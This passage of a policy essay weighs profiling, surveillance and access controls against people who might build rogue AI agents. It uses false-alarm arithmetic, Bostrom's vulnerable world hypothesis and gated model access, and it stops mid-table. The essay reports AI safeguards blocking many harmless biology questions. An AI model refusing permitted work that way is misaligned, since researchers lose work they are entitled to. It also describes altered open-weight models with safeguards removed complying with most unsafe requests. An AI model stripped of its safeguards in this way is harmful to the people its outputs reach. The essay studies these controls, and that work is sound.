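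The EU court's 2022 judgment on airline passenger records set other limits. Governments may use the records only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel. They must decide in advance which criteria will flag a passenger, which rules out machine-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. The criteria may not discriminate, even indirectly, and a person must check every match. Governments also may not keep everyone's records for five years. To keep a passenger's records longer than six months, they need objective evidence that the passenger poses a risk.

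The judgment concerns flights, but a mass search of AI users in Europe would probably face similar arguments. The requirement for fixed criteria would be a particular problem, because people building rogue AI could learn the criteria and adapt.

### Is building a rogue AI a crime?

As of late 2026, no country appears to have made building or releasing a rogue AI an offence in itself. Existing laws cover some of what a builder might do. Stealing a company's model weights is a crime, as Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing Google's trade secrets shows. American law also punishes anyone who releases, or tries to release, a program to damage other people's computers. If an agent killed people as its maker intended, the maker would be guilty of murder.

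But a builder who downloads an open-weight model, rents computers under a real name and writes an agent may break no law until the agent does something harmful. Prosecutors could charge an attempt if they could prove that the builder intended to commit an existing crime and took a substantial step towards it. That intention is hard to prove if the builder never wrote it down, and the reckless artist with a self-sustaining swarm doesn't have it.

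British law applies at an earlier stage. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, any preparation for an act of terrorism is a crime that can carry a life sentence. A builder who wanted to kill people for a political, religious or ideological cause could go to prison for ordinary steps such as renting a server. The offence doesn't cover a builder with only a personal grudge, but after the Southport attack the government said it would close this gap for people who plan mass killings.

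Laws written for AI mostly regulate large companies. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the biggest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, including some in which they lose control of a model. Violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each. The EU's rules for the most powerful models also rely on fines, and neither set of rules was written with lone builders in mind.

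This gap limits what American police can do with a profile. If building a rogue AI isn't a "definable criminal activity", they can't arrest a suspected builder or put them in a shared database for that alone. They could talk to the person or ask a company to close the person's account, but the person could open another elsewhere. In Europe, the gap might allow more profiling. The AI Act bans predictions of *crimes*, so an agency could argue that the ban doesn't cover a program that predicts lawful but dangerous behaviour.

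Legislators could create an offence modelled on the law on biological weapons. In the United States it is a crime to possess a dangerous biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies, so the police can act before an attack. Legislators writing an equivalent for AI would have to define what makes an AI agent uncontrollable and protect researchers who build such agents inside sealed test environments. They would also have to decide whether recklessness is enough for a conviction, because a law that required intent would miss people who build these agents recklessly, who may be the larger group.

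### When the target is dissent

The costs described so far come from mistakes, but a government can also build a profile to find people who have done nothing more than disagree with it. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system that censors and monitors China's internet. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leak in September 2025 exposed 572 gibibytes of internal documents and software from Geedge and a related laboratory.

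*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analysed the company's meeting minutes and progress reports. The company's researchers were exploring how language models could combine location histories, social ties and browsing into profiles of people the researchers considered "harmful". They wanted to anticipate what these people might do next, and with whom. In 2024 they complained of "GPU limitations", a shortage of AI chips, and turned to older methods that rely on stored facts and the links between them.

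The documents show an ambition rather than a working system. Benson and Goldstein write that the system's current abilities are unclear and that its predictions may be weaker than its designers hope. They also want tighter American controls on chip exports, and it suits their argument to link those controls to Geedge's slower progress. But the complaints about chips do appear in the company's own files.

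There are other cases like Geedge. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study of more than 300,000 Chinese procurement records on surveillance in regions such as Tibet and Xinjiang. The system's vocabulary includes the phrase "Eliminate Unseen Threats". Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had tried to use Claude to build systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

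False alarms give such a government little reason to stop. If it wants people to be afraid, visiting a harmless person works almost as well as visiting a real critic. Low precision is a drawback only for an agency that cares about the people it wrongly flags, or has to answer to someone who does.

Democracies can drift in this direction through vague definitions. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security confirmed using digital tools to search visa and green card applicants' posts for signs of "extremist" rhetoric. The commentary raises the question of how officials would define such terms, and whether criticising certain countries could be enough. Officials could stretch the term "rogue AI" just as easily. A government might apply it to a model that answers forbidden questions, then search for builders among people who want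 uncensored information.

### Can oversight limit the damage?

Defenders of screening reply that these costs are a reason to run it well, and they can point to improvements. TSA confused fewer people with suspects after it took over watchlist matching from the airlines and began to collect every passenger's full name and date of birth. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that the old redress process for the No Fly list violated Americans' right to due process. The government then told seven of the 13 people who had sued that they were not on the list. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat* notes that the government now tells Americans whether they are on the list, though it generally doesn't tell travellers why they face extra screening.

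Audits have worked too. In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed closed FBI investigations and found that in 72 percent of them the FBI had been late to remove people from the watchlist. Outsiders could not have discovered that. Redress need not take much staff time. If 5 percent of the 100,000 harmless people flagged by the strong imaginary test appealed, and each appeal took 10 hours, the work would occupy about 28 employees for a year. An agency that can spare 78 staff-years to find builders can probably spare another 28 for appeals.

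The improvements came slowly, though, and mostly because people sued. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said FBI agents had offered to take him off the No Fly list if he informed on his mosque. The government removed him in 2016, during his lawsuit, and then argued that the case was over. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it could continue. Oversight bodies are also easy to disable. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had exposed how little the bulk phone records achieved, lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed three of its members.

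Redress also works much better for mistaken identity than for mistaken predictions. A traveller who shares a name with a terrorist can show a passport with a different date of birth. Someone whom a profile flags as a future builder of rogue AI can't prove that they won't build it. A reviewer could at most check whether the facts behind the flag are true, which wouldn't clear a safety researcher who had in fact asked a model how it would copy itself.

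## Can the size of the possible harm justify many false alarms?

A wrongly flagged person can lose an account, a job or years of freedom. But if acting on flags stops someone from killing a million people, a government might reasonably accept a great many such losses. This is the strongest argument for using a profile that is nearly always wrong, and it is consistent with the arithmetic of false alarms.

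### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at global cooperation. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. He said it was an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

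Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagined that it had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Nobody could then remove the ingredients from circulation or deter what he called the apocalyptic residual from using them. The remaining option would be preventive policing, his term for catching each attacker during the preparations.

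In one version of such policing, everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, which Bostrom gave the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Software analyzes the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send the police.

Another version is much closer to profiling. A state without such tags might lock people up whenever unreliable indicators suggested a greater than 1 percent chance that they would try to destroy a city. Bostrom expected that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

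He was predicting and exploring these policies, and he did not say whether he supported them overall. He wrote that the hypothesis is a reason to favour more surveillance, and a stronger reason the more likely it is to be true, but that there are also weighty reasons against more surveillance. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, nevertheless call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution". This has some basis, since a summary at the top of his paper lists worldwide real-time surveillance as something civilisation would need for general protection against such inventions. But he could think that full protection requires surveillance without thinking that its benefits outweigh its harms.

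If 1 flag in 10,000 is correct, jailing everyone flagged means jailing 9,999 innocent people for each builder. That is about a hundred times as many as he expected the public in his scenario to accept.

### When does acting on a flag pay?

The argument can be written as a rule. Acting on a flag pays if

p × e × H > C

where p is the chance that the flagged person is dangerous, e is the chance that acting on a dangerous person prevents the harm, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of acting.

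In this example, p is 1 in 10,000, and a builder nobody stops has a 10 percent chance of causing the harm. Prison always prevents the harm, so its e is 10 percent. A phone call changes the mind of one builder in ten, so its e is 1 percent. Each death counts as 40 lost years of life, ten years in prison as 10 lost years, and a phone call as two lost hours, one for the caller and one for the person called.

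| Harm | Average gain from a phone call (cost: 2 hours) | Average gain from prison (cost: 10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that kills 10 people | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
| The destruction of a city of a million | 40 years | 400 years |
| The death of all 8 billion people | 320,000 years | 3.2 million years |

The phone call is worth making even to prevent an attack that kills 10 people, but prison in that case would do about 2,500 times as much harm as it prevented. Although the flag is equally unreliable in every row, prison would prevent 40 times as much harm as it did if the threat were the loss of a city, and 320,000 times as much if the threat were extinction.

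If H is the whole of humanity, the rule favours prison for anyone with more than about a 1 in 3 billion chance of being a builder. A person picked at random has a 1 in a million chance under Bostrom's estimate, and even someone cleared by the strong imaginary test has a chance of about 1 in 100 million. The rule would therefore favour jailing everyone, flagged or not, so the profile would make no difference.

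### When one miss is enough

One mistake in that result is counting the same rescue many times, since stopping a builder saves humanity only if no other builder succeeds.

Suppose there are 10 builders, each with a 40 percent chance of causing extinction. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4 percent. Jailing one of them lowers it only to 99.0 percent, so the real value of e is 0.4 percent instead of 40. Jailing five lowers the chance to 92 percent. If each builder had only a 1 percent chance of success, jailing five would nearly halve the total risk, from 9.6 to 4.9 percent. Catching some of the builders therefore reduces the risk by a larger proportion when each one is unlikely to succeed.

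Bostrom estimated that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from technologies like the easy atomic bomb by only 5 or 10 percent. The reduction is so small because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. Killing 15 percent of humanity would take about 1,200 attackers if each could kill a million people, but only two if each could kill a billion.

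Suppose 1,000 people are willing to attack, and the number of attackers needed is between one and 1,000, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people prevents devastation only if more than 500 attackers are needed, which has a chance of log 2 / log 1,000, or 10 percent. If the range runs up to a million, and a million people are willing, the chance is 5 percent. Even a search that caught 99 percent of the willing people would leave a third of the risk in the first case and two thirds in the second.

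A defender of profiling can accept all this and reply that removing 5 percent of an enormous risk is still worth a lot. If there were a 10 percent chance that 1.2 billion people would die, reducing that chance by a twentieth would save 6 million lives on average. Bostrom also thought screening could do more while a technology was new and only specialists in certain laboratories could use it. Closer checks on applicants to those laboratories might make a real difference for a few years and leave time to prepare other defences. This is a good reply, but it supports screening a small group with dangerous access more than it supports searching a whole population.

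The search could also create new enemies. In *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, the astronomer Ćirković (2025) argues that repression adds to the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. His proposals include deradicalisation and mapping dangerous technologies in advance, and he presents his ideas as additions to Bostrom's framework rather than criticisms of it.

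A novel is weak evidence, but the effect wouldn't have to be large to cancel the policy's benefit. An agency that jails 9,999 innocent people for each builder gains nothing if one in 10,000 of those innocent people has a friend or relative who becomes a builder in response. If it jailed a hundred innocent people for each builder, the same rate would offset only about 1% of the gain, and the policy would fail only if there were one new builder for every hundred innocent prisoners.

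### Staff time

The rule compares acting on a flag with doing nothing, but investigators could spend the same time on other work. Forty-hour investigations of the 100,000 people flagged by the strong test would take about 2,200 staff-years and find 10 builders, or one for every 400,000 hours of work. In the earlier Prevent example, with eight future attackers among 885 people, investigations of the same length would find one attacker about every 4,400 hours. If tips about builders were equally good, investigating them would find about 90 times as many builders per hour as investigating people flagged by the test.

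But a government that expected to lose cities could hire more people and leave most of the watching to software. Bostrom calculated that if his tags cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. If the software raised a false alarm about each person once every thousand days, there would be 8 million false alarms a day among eight billion people. If an officer needed 10 minutes for each, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them all, which is fewer than many countries employ in their police forces.

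The shortage of staff is therefore a serious objection to investigating flagged people in depth, but a weaker one to watching everybody all the time. Ten minutes might not be enough, though, to recognise someone building a rogue AI. Bostrom notes that officers could see whatever people type, even if it is later encrypted. But a builder's code may look like any other developer's. Cremer and Kemp point to the poor record of American mass surveillance against terrorism, but the tags would record far more than any of those programmes did.

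### Powers that outlast the danger

A system able to stop any attacker could also stop any opponent of the government. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by seizing emergency powers that become permanent. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and it became a basis for much of the surveillance that followed. Cremer and Kemp also point out that the militaries, powerful states and large technology companies that would control a surveillance system are often the ones creating the hazards. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) likewise see Bostrom's hypothesis as the most dramatic example of where embracing security thinking uncritically can lead.

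The risk that surveillance leads to dictatorship belongs in the calculation, and it can be as large as the benefit. Suppose a surveillance programme reduces the chance of extinction this century from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, but creates a 0.2 percent chance of a permanent world dictatorship. If such a dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction, the programme's expected harm equals its expected benefit. Multiplying the estimated harm from rogue AI by a thousand settles the question only if the estimated harm from dictatorship stays the same.

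Bostrom discussed this danger himself under the name "turnkey totalitarianism", and his replies are worth taking seriously. He argued that a state may have only days between the discovery of a black ball and its first use, so it could be too late to start building a system in an emergency. A system built carefully in calm times might even lower the risk of tyranny, because the state would not need to rush out a worse one later. Its designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use, and show officials only the information they need. He called this "structured transparency", and left open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

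In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) takes a position between Bostrom and the critics. He takes the hypothesis seriously but considers universal surveillance an extreme solution, best kept for a world that is very likely to be vulnerable and close to a catastrophic invention. Even then, he doubts that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. He asks whether someone could design a system that detects catastrophic risks while strongly guaranteeing people's liberties, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He finds it encouraging that existing systems mostly lack outside oversight, because this means that designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. The idea is so far a research question without a design.

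Cremer and Kemp see democracy as the main safeguard. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve any policy meant to reduce such risks, and they expect democracies to moderate extreme measures. But if Bostrom is right that frightened voters would support jailing a hundred innocent people per plotter, a vote would authorise the policy instead of preventing it. An elected legislature also passed the Patriot Act. Citizens who deliberated before any attack might well choose differently, which is a reason to hold the debate early.

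### Rights and numbers

Under the rule, a large enough benefit to others can outweigh the loss of ten years of an innocent person's life. Many philosophers and courts reject this. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what anyone may do to a person, even when violating them would produce a better overall outcome. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked passenger planes. Shooting down a plane might have saved many people on the ground, and the passengers would probably have died anyway, but the court held that the state may not treat innocent people as mere objects in an effort to save others.

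The obvious reply is that no right is worth letting the world end. Even Nozick left open whether rights could give way to prevent a moral catastrophe. Some philosophers hold that rights normally forbid harming some people to protect others, but give way once the stakes pass a very high threshold. States also confine innocent people during epidemics, and few object to a short quarantine.

Extinction would pass any plausible threshold, so this reply succeeds against the view that rights are absolute. It does much less to justify jailing people on a profile. A quarantine usually lasts days or weeks and follows a known exposure, and an infected person can spread a disease without choosing to. Someone flagged by a profile would become dangerous only after making a series of choices that 9,999 in 10,000 flagged people will never make. A threshold that permits a terrible act to avert a catastrophe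 also seems to require good evidence that the act would avert it, and a flag that is right once in 10,000 times is very poor evidence.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

The rule has a more general problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. In the version that Cremer and Kemp retell, a stranger who claims to be a wizard promises the philosopher Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The claim is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that even when multiplied by a tiny probability, it exceeds the value of the wallet. Anyone who follows the rule strictly has to hand over the wallet. An official could likewise justify jailing almost anyone by imagining a large enough catastrophe.

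The number of lives counted can be far larger than 8 billion. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation by Bostrom that assumes a 1 percent chance of a future with 10^54 people. On that assumption, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives. Cremer and Kemp object that such calculations combine guesses about probability with a particular view of what makes the future valuable, and that the result can look more scientific than it is.

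The risk from any one flagged person is tiny even if, as people who worry about AI often reply, the danger as a whole is not. If 1 flag in 10,000 is right and each builder has a 10 percent chance of success, a given flagged person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring risks that fall below some threshold of plausibility, though they acknowledge good reasons to accept even the strange conclusions. But an agency that applied such a threshold to each flag separately could ignore a danger that is large in total. For example, 100,000 flags, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, add up to one expected catastrophe. The agency should therefore judge its policy towards all 100,000 people together.

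But to judge the whole policy, we also have to count its rare bad effects. In the earlier example with 2,000 AI safety researchers, the profile flagged 1,600 of them along with about 10 builders. If each builder had a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, jailing all 10 would prevent one extinction on average, ignoring overlap between them. If each researcher had a 1 in 1,600 chance of making a discovery that prevented extinction, jailing all 1,600 would allow one extinction on average. The two effects would cancel out, however large H is. Nobody knows whether the researchers' real chance is higher or lower than that, so we can't tell whether the mass arrest would make extinction less likely.

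### Matching the response to the probability

Most of these objections are much weaker against mild responses. In a note to his scenario of mass imprisonment, Bostrom suggested that a state might merely bar people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials they would need. In another note, he suggested requiring only people on a list of heightened concern to wear the tags. He also imagined sending anonymised recordings of suspicious activity to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and identifying the person to the authorities only if at least ten of the citizens thought the activity warranted further investigation.

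A sensible agency would start with the step that uses the fewest resources while still providing new information, and go further only if the result raised the probability that the person was dangerous. The table gives one possible scale for a population in which one person in a million is a builder. The minimum probabilities are a judgement, but the likelihood ratios follow from them.

| Response | Minimum chance that the person is a builder | Combined likelihood ratio needed |
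|---|---|---|
| A phone call or a question about an order | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Refusing a large order of computing power, with a quick appeal | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A 40-hour investigation | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| A search of the person's home | 1 in 3 | 500,000 |
| Prison, after a trial | 95 in 100 | 19 million |

The strong imaginary test, with a likelihood ratio of 99, only just meets the threshold for a phone call. Justifying a prison sentence would take further evidence about 190,000 times as common among builders as among the harmless people the test also flagged. A profile can't provide evidence that strong, but stolen model weights and a written plan to release them might.

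Mild responses can also do harm. If a company refused computing power to everyone the profile flagged, most of the safety researchers would be unable to do their work until someone heard their appeals. A phone call can also alert a real builder, who may then hide the evidence, so an investigator who already has strong grounds for suspicion may do better to wait before calling.

The rule can't produce such a scale when H is extinction. Suppose an agency could establish the truth about a flagged person within a week, and a builder's 10 percent chance of success were spread evenly over ten years. Jailing the person for that week would save about 6,000 years of life on average, while taking away one week of the person's freedom. An official who relied on the rule alone would therefore always jail the person rather than make a phone call. Legislators would have to set the minimum probability for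 each response beforehand, and hold officials to those minimums even when they believe that everyone's life is at stake.

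## Would controlling access work better than profiling people?

A profile of the general public can justify little more than a phone call, because almost everyone it flags is harmless. An agency can do much better by using the same test at a gate, a checkpoint that screens only people who ask for something that a builder needs and most other people don't.

Suppose that, in the population of 10 million with 10 builders, eight of the builders need a tool that only 2,000 people use, and everyone who wants it has to pass a check. One in 250 of the tool's users would be a builder, which is 4,000 times the base rate in the whole population. The strong imaginary test (99 percent sensitivity, 1 percent false alarms) would flag about eight builders and 20 harmless people, so its precision would be about 28 percent, compared with about 0.01 percent in the whole population. Investigating all 28 for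 40 hours each would take one employee about seven months, compared with about 2,200 staff-years for everyone the test flags in the whole population.

The other two builders never meet the gate, so even a perfect check there would miss them.

The improvement depends on how strongly the tool attracts builders compared with everyone else. The table applies the same test to other gates.

| People who use the gate | Builders among them | Builders flagged | Harmless people flagged | Precision |
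|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | about 1 in 130 |
| 1 million | 8 | 8 | 10,000 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 9% |

On the scale of responses suggested earlier, a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone is a builder was enough to refuse a large order of computing power, with a quick appeal available. The chance is well above that at the gate with 100,000 users and just below it at the gate with a million.

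Access controls are also harder to avoid than profiles, because a builder needs a model and something to run it on. But nobody has a test of intentions as good as the hypothetical one. Most real controls check people's identities, but knowing who someone is doesn't show that they are harmless.

### Renting computing power

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers, make sure that foreign resellers ran similar checks, and report certain transactions involving large AI models. In March 2025 *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not enacted, and the department appears not to have adopted it since.

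The rules that the United States did adopt mainly concern China. In January 2026 the government set conditions for exporting certain chips there, including that the buyer rigorously screen its own customers to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). A broader rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or that have a parent company there (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting round existing chip controls by renting computers in third countries.

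A data centre can follow both rules by finding out where its customers and their owners are based, without asking what they intend to run. Someone in Ohio building a rogue AI who rents eight chips under their real name would pass the check.

Large cloud companies also make many new customers ask permission before they rent the strongest chips, mostly to prevent fraud and ration supply. They don't appear to publish how many requests they refuse. Cloud computing has millions of customers, so even a good test of intentions would have low precision unless a company applied it only to unusually large orders. A customer refused by one company can try another, including providers that accept cryptocurrency without checking identity.

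### Verified users of the strongest models

AI companies have much narrower access controls of their own. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic, the two had the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some of its safeguards lifted. The company offers a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, only to organisations it has vetted.

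Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access for security professionals, whose ordinary work, such as analysing malware, can otherwise set off the company's safeguards. Applicants describe their work, prove their identity and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic considers whether an organisation's main business is defence, whether somebody could divert the model or force the organisation to hand over access, and who the work is ultimately for. Anthropic and the US government together review every organisation that wants the highest level.

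Individuals can get only the lowest level of access. At the upper two levels, Anthropic limits each organisation to 75 or 25 approved users, depending on the level. Twenty-seven organisations with 75 users each would have about 2,000 approved users in total, so the group size in the opening example is realistic. The example's share of builders is an assumption, because nobody knows whether even one would apply.

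OpenAI calls its equivalent Daybreak. According to OpenAI, individuals who want the lower tier, Blue, must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity, and register a physical security key for signing in. The process includes checking a government identity document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Only approved organisations can apply for the upper tier, Red, which gives access to models specialised for cybersecurity.

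For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits access to approved organisations. Applicants must show who they are, which institution they belong to, and that their research fits its mission. The terms also cover insider threats, including regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for these threats. Approved organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. In effect, OpenAI relies on employers to vet individual scientists, whereas in the United States the FBI checks everyone who handles the most dangerous pathogens.

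Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it turns away, or how many of those were legitimate. There is more evidence about the software that blocks questions from people who haven't been approved for access. Anthropic knowingly launched Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. In one outside test, the safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, including every high-school biology question, while an older Claude model answered all 120.

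Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these biology blocks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. If the update let through only harmless questions, about 85 percent of the earlier blocks were false alarms by Anthropic's later standard. The true share was probably higher, because Fable 5 still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, most of which is presumably legitimate. An access program for professionals is meant to solve that problem, and Anthropic has since opened one for the life sciences.

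These programmes deal with hacking and biology rather than rogue AI, but they could still hinder a builder whose agent had to break into computers to survive. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 also gave weaker answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, which is a more direct obstacle to building a rogue one. That restriction also affects the many researchers and developers who ask such questions for their work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected its safeguards to block some harmless requests at first.

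Companies still need to monitor people after verifying them. Anthropic's cyber programme, for example, generally requires Anthropic to keep customers' data so that it can look for misuse after approval. But a company that does this monitors only a few thousand people, who have agreed to it.

### Model weights and large training runs

Each AI company decides which employees and machines can reach its model weights, and tries to keep everyone else out. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND set out five levels of protection, from one that would stop amateurs to one that might stop the most capable governments. No company publishes an error rate for its access controls. A company could count the employees it wrongly refused, but it might never learn of a successful theft.

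Perhaps only a few hundred people at a company need access to the weights, so restricting that access affects fewer people than most other controls would. It also protects something a builder can't easily get elsewhere. However, Bollinger and colleagues expect weight theft to become less central as more of a model's ability comes from the computing it does while answering. What an agent does with ordinary paid access to a model would then matter more.

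Governments have also tried to track who trains large models. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10^25 calculations. A 2023 US executive order required reports at ten times that amount until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law also applies only to developers of very large models.

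These thresholds are too high for ordinary people to reach. A single top-end AI chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second would need about 800 years to reach the European one. False alarms about students and hobbyists are therefore not a problem, but almost any lone builder would also fall outside the rules. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to train one, and adjusting it takes a tiny fraction of the computing. The rules also concern the model's size and the developer's paperwork, not anyone's intentions.

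### Checking the order as well as the customer

Biologists have more experience with controlling access. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from companies that synthesise it, and someone could use such DNA to build a dangerous virus. Bostrom suggested that governments could restrict DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. He thought this would offer only partial protection against some of the inventions he feared.

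Many providers already screen their orders. In 2009 a group of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check each customer and compare each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Unlike the customer check, the sequence check can flag a request for part of the smallpox virus even when the customer has a clean record.

Two separate checks can also give stronger evidence together than either gives alone. Suppose a suspicious order is 99 times as common among builders as among harmless customers, a failed customer check is 10 times as common, and the two checks make errors independently. In the gate with 2,000 users, someone who placed a suspicious order and failed the customer check would have about an 80 percent chance of being a builder.

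DNA screening, the best-established access control in biology, still produces false hits because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives. To limit these, the US government issued guidance in 2010 that advised providers to flag a stretch of DNA only if its closest known match belonged to a listed pathogen or toxin. An expert then reviews each hit and may ask what the customer wants the DNA for. Providers have published little about how many harmless orders they flag, so outsiders can't calculate the screening's precision.

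The evidence on misses is clearer. In a test MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 providers shipped disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. After the developers updated their software, it still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work.

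An order for computing power has no sequence to check. The provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but usually not what the customer runs on them. Software that screens requests to a closed model is a closer parallel, because it checks each request regardless of who made it. But it works only while the model runs on a company's computers.

### What happens outside the gates

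Most of these access controls don't affect builders who run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Versions of these models with the safeguards removed are easy to find. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 collections of altered models on Hugging Face, which had been downloaded 43.1 million times. The unaltered models complied with 19.2 percent of unsafe requests, and the altered ones with 80 percent. One person can download many models, so the number of users is unknown, but it is clearly too large for downloading one to be a useful sign that someone might build rogue AI.

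Bollinger and colleagues also worked out what outsiders can observe when an AI agent runs in different places:

- When a company runs an agent in the cloud, the company and its providers hold detailed records, but an outsider sees almost nothing unless somebody leaks or misconfigures something.
- When an agent comes inside a product from another company, the seller can see patterns across all its customers, while each customer sees only part of its own activity.
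- When an agent runs on someone's own computer but does its reasoning through a company's model, every step sends a request to a known address on the internet.
- When both the agent and the model run on private hardware, there is close to nothing to see from outside.

The third arrangement is the most promising for monitoring, but millions of ordinary developers send the same kind of traffic, so only unusual amounts or timing would stand out. One specialist whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed said that years of attempts to detect abnormal behaviour automatically had never really succeeded, and that signatures of known threats had worked better. Nobody has such signatures for people building rogue AI.

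In the fourth arrangement, the first outside sign may be a complaint from someone who has dealt with the agent. Bollinger and colleagues note that public databases already collect reports of AI incidents, but that no government or company has committed to investigating them.

For now, access controls can reach some builders because of the hardware they need. The specialists estimated that running a model near the frontier takes at least eight to 16 data-centre chips, and 72 or more for some designs. One of them, a software engineer, described models that run on machines costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart". The engineer also said memory prices had tripled between 2024 and early 2026, which pushes people towards rented computers.

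This protection probably won't last for models of any given ability. If better software and chips halved the hardware needed each year, a model that takes 16 chips today would run on one in four years. The strongest models of that time might still need a data centre, and defenders could use those models. But if today's best models are already capable enough to be dangerous, controls on computing power would only delay builders by a few years.

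### Students and small firms

Access controls also produce false alarms, mostly by blocking legitimate users who don't belong to an institution. Anthropic offers one of its plans for scientists only to principal investigators at academic or nonprofit institutions, who can then add members of their laboratories. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause considerable trouble for some researchers.

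People who are refused access may never learn why. OpenAI says its support staff can't overturn a failed Daybreak verification or give details of the checks behind it, and that the programme is closed to people in some regions. OpenAI also found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and asked their owners to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

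Suppose that 400 of the 2,000 people who want a tool are students and independent researchers, including six of the eight builders. If the company accepted only people from established institutions, it would refuse six builders and 394 harmless people, so about 1 refusal in 67 would stop a builder. It would still let in the two builders who work at established institutions. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the most dangerous applicant could be one of those two.

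These false alarms do far less damage than most false alarms in policing. People who fail OpenAI's check can still use ChatGPT with its normal safeguards, and a blurry document alone doesn't get them reported to the police. But independent researchers have found many of the flaws in commercial software, and a permanent refusal could keep such researchers from finding flaws in AI. A company could reduce this risk by letting a university or another researcher vouch for an applicant, or by letting applicants work with the model in a restricted environment before getting full access.

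### Gates, tips and profiles compared

The table compares the three methods using the fair imaginary test (80 percent sensitivity, 10 percent false alarms) and then a 40-hour investigation of everyone flagged. Nobody has counted tips about builders, so the column for tips uses the Prevent example, in which 10 of the 8,778 people reported were dangerous.

| | Profile of everyone | Tips | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
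| People assessed | 10 million | 8,778 | 2,000 |
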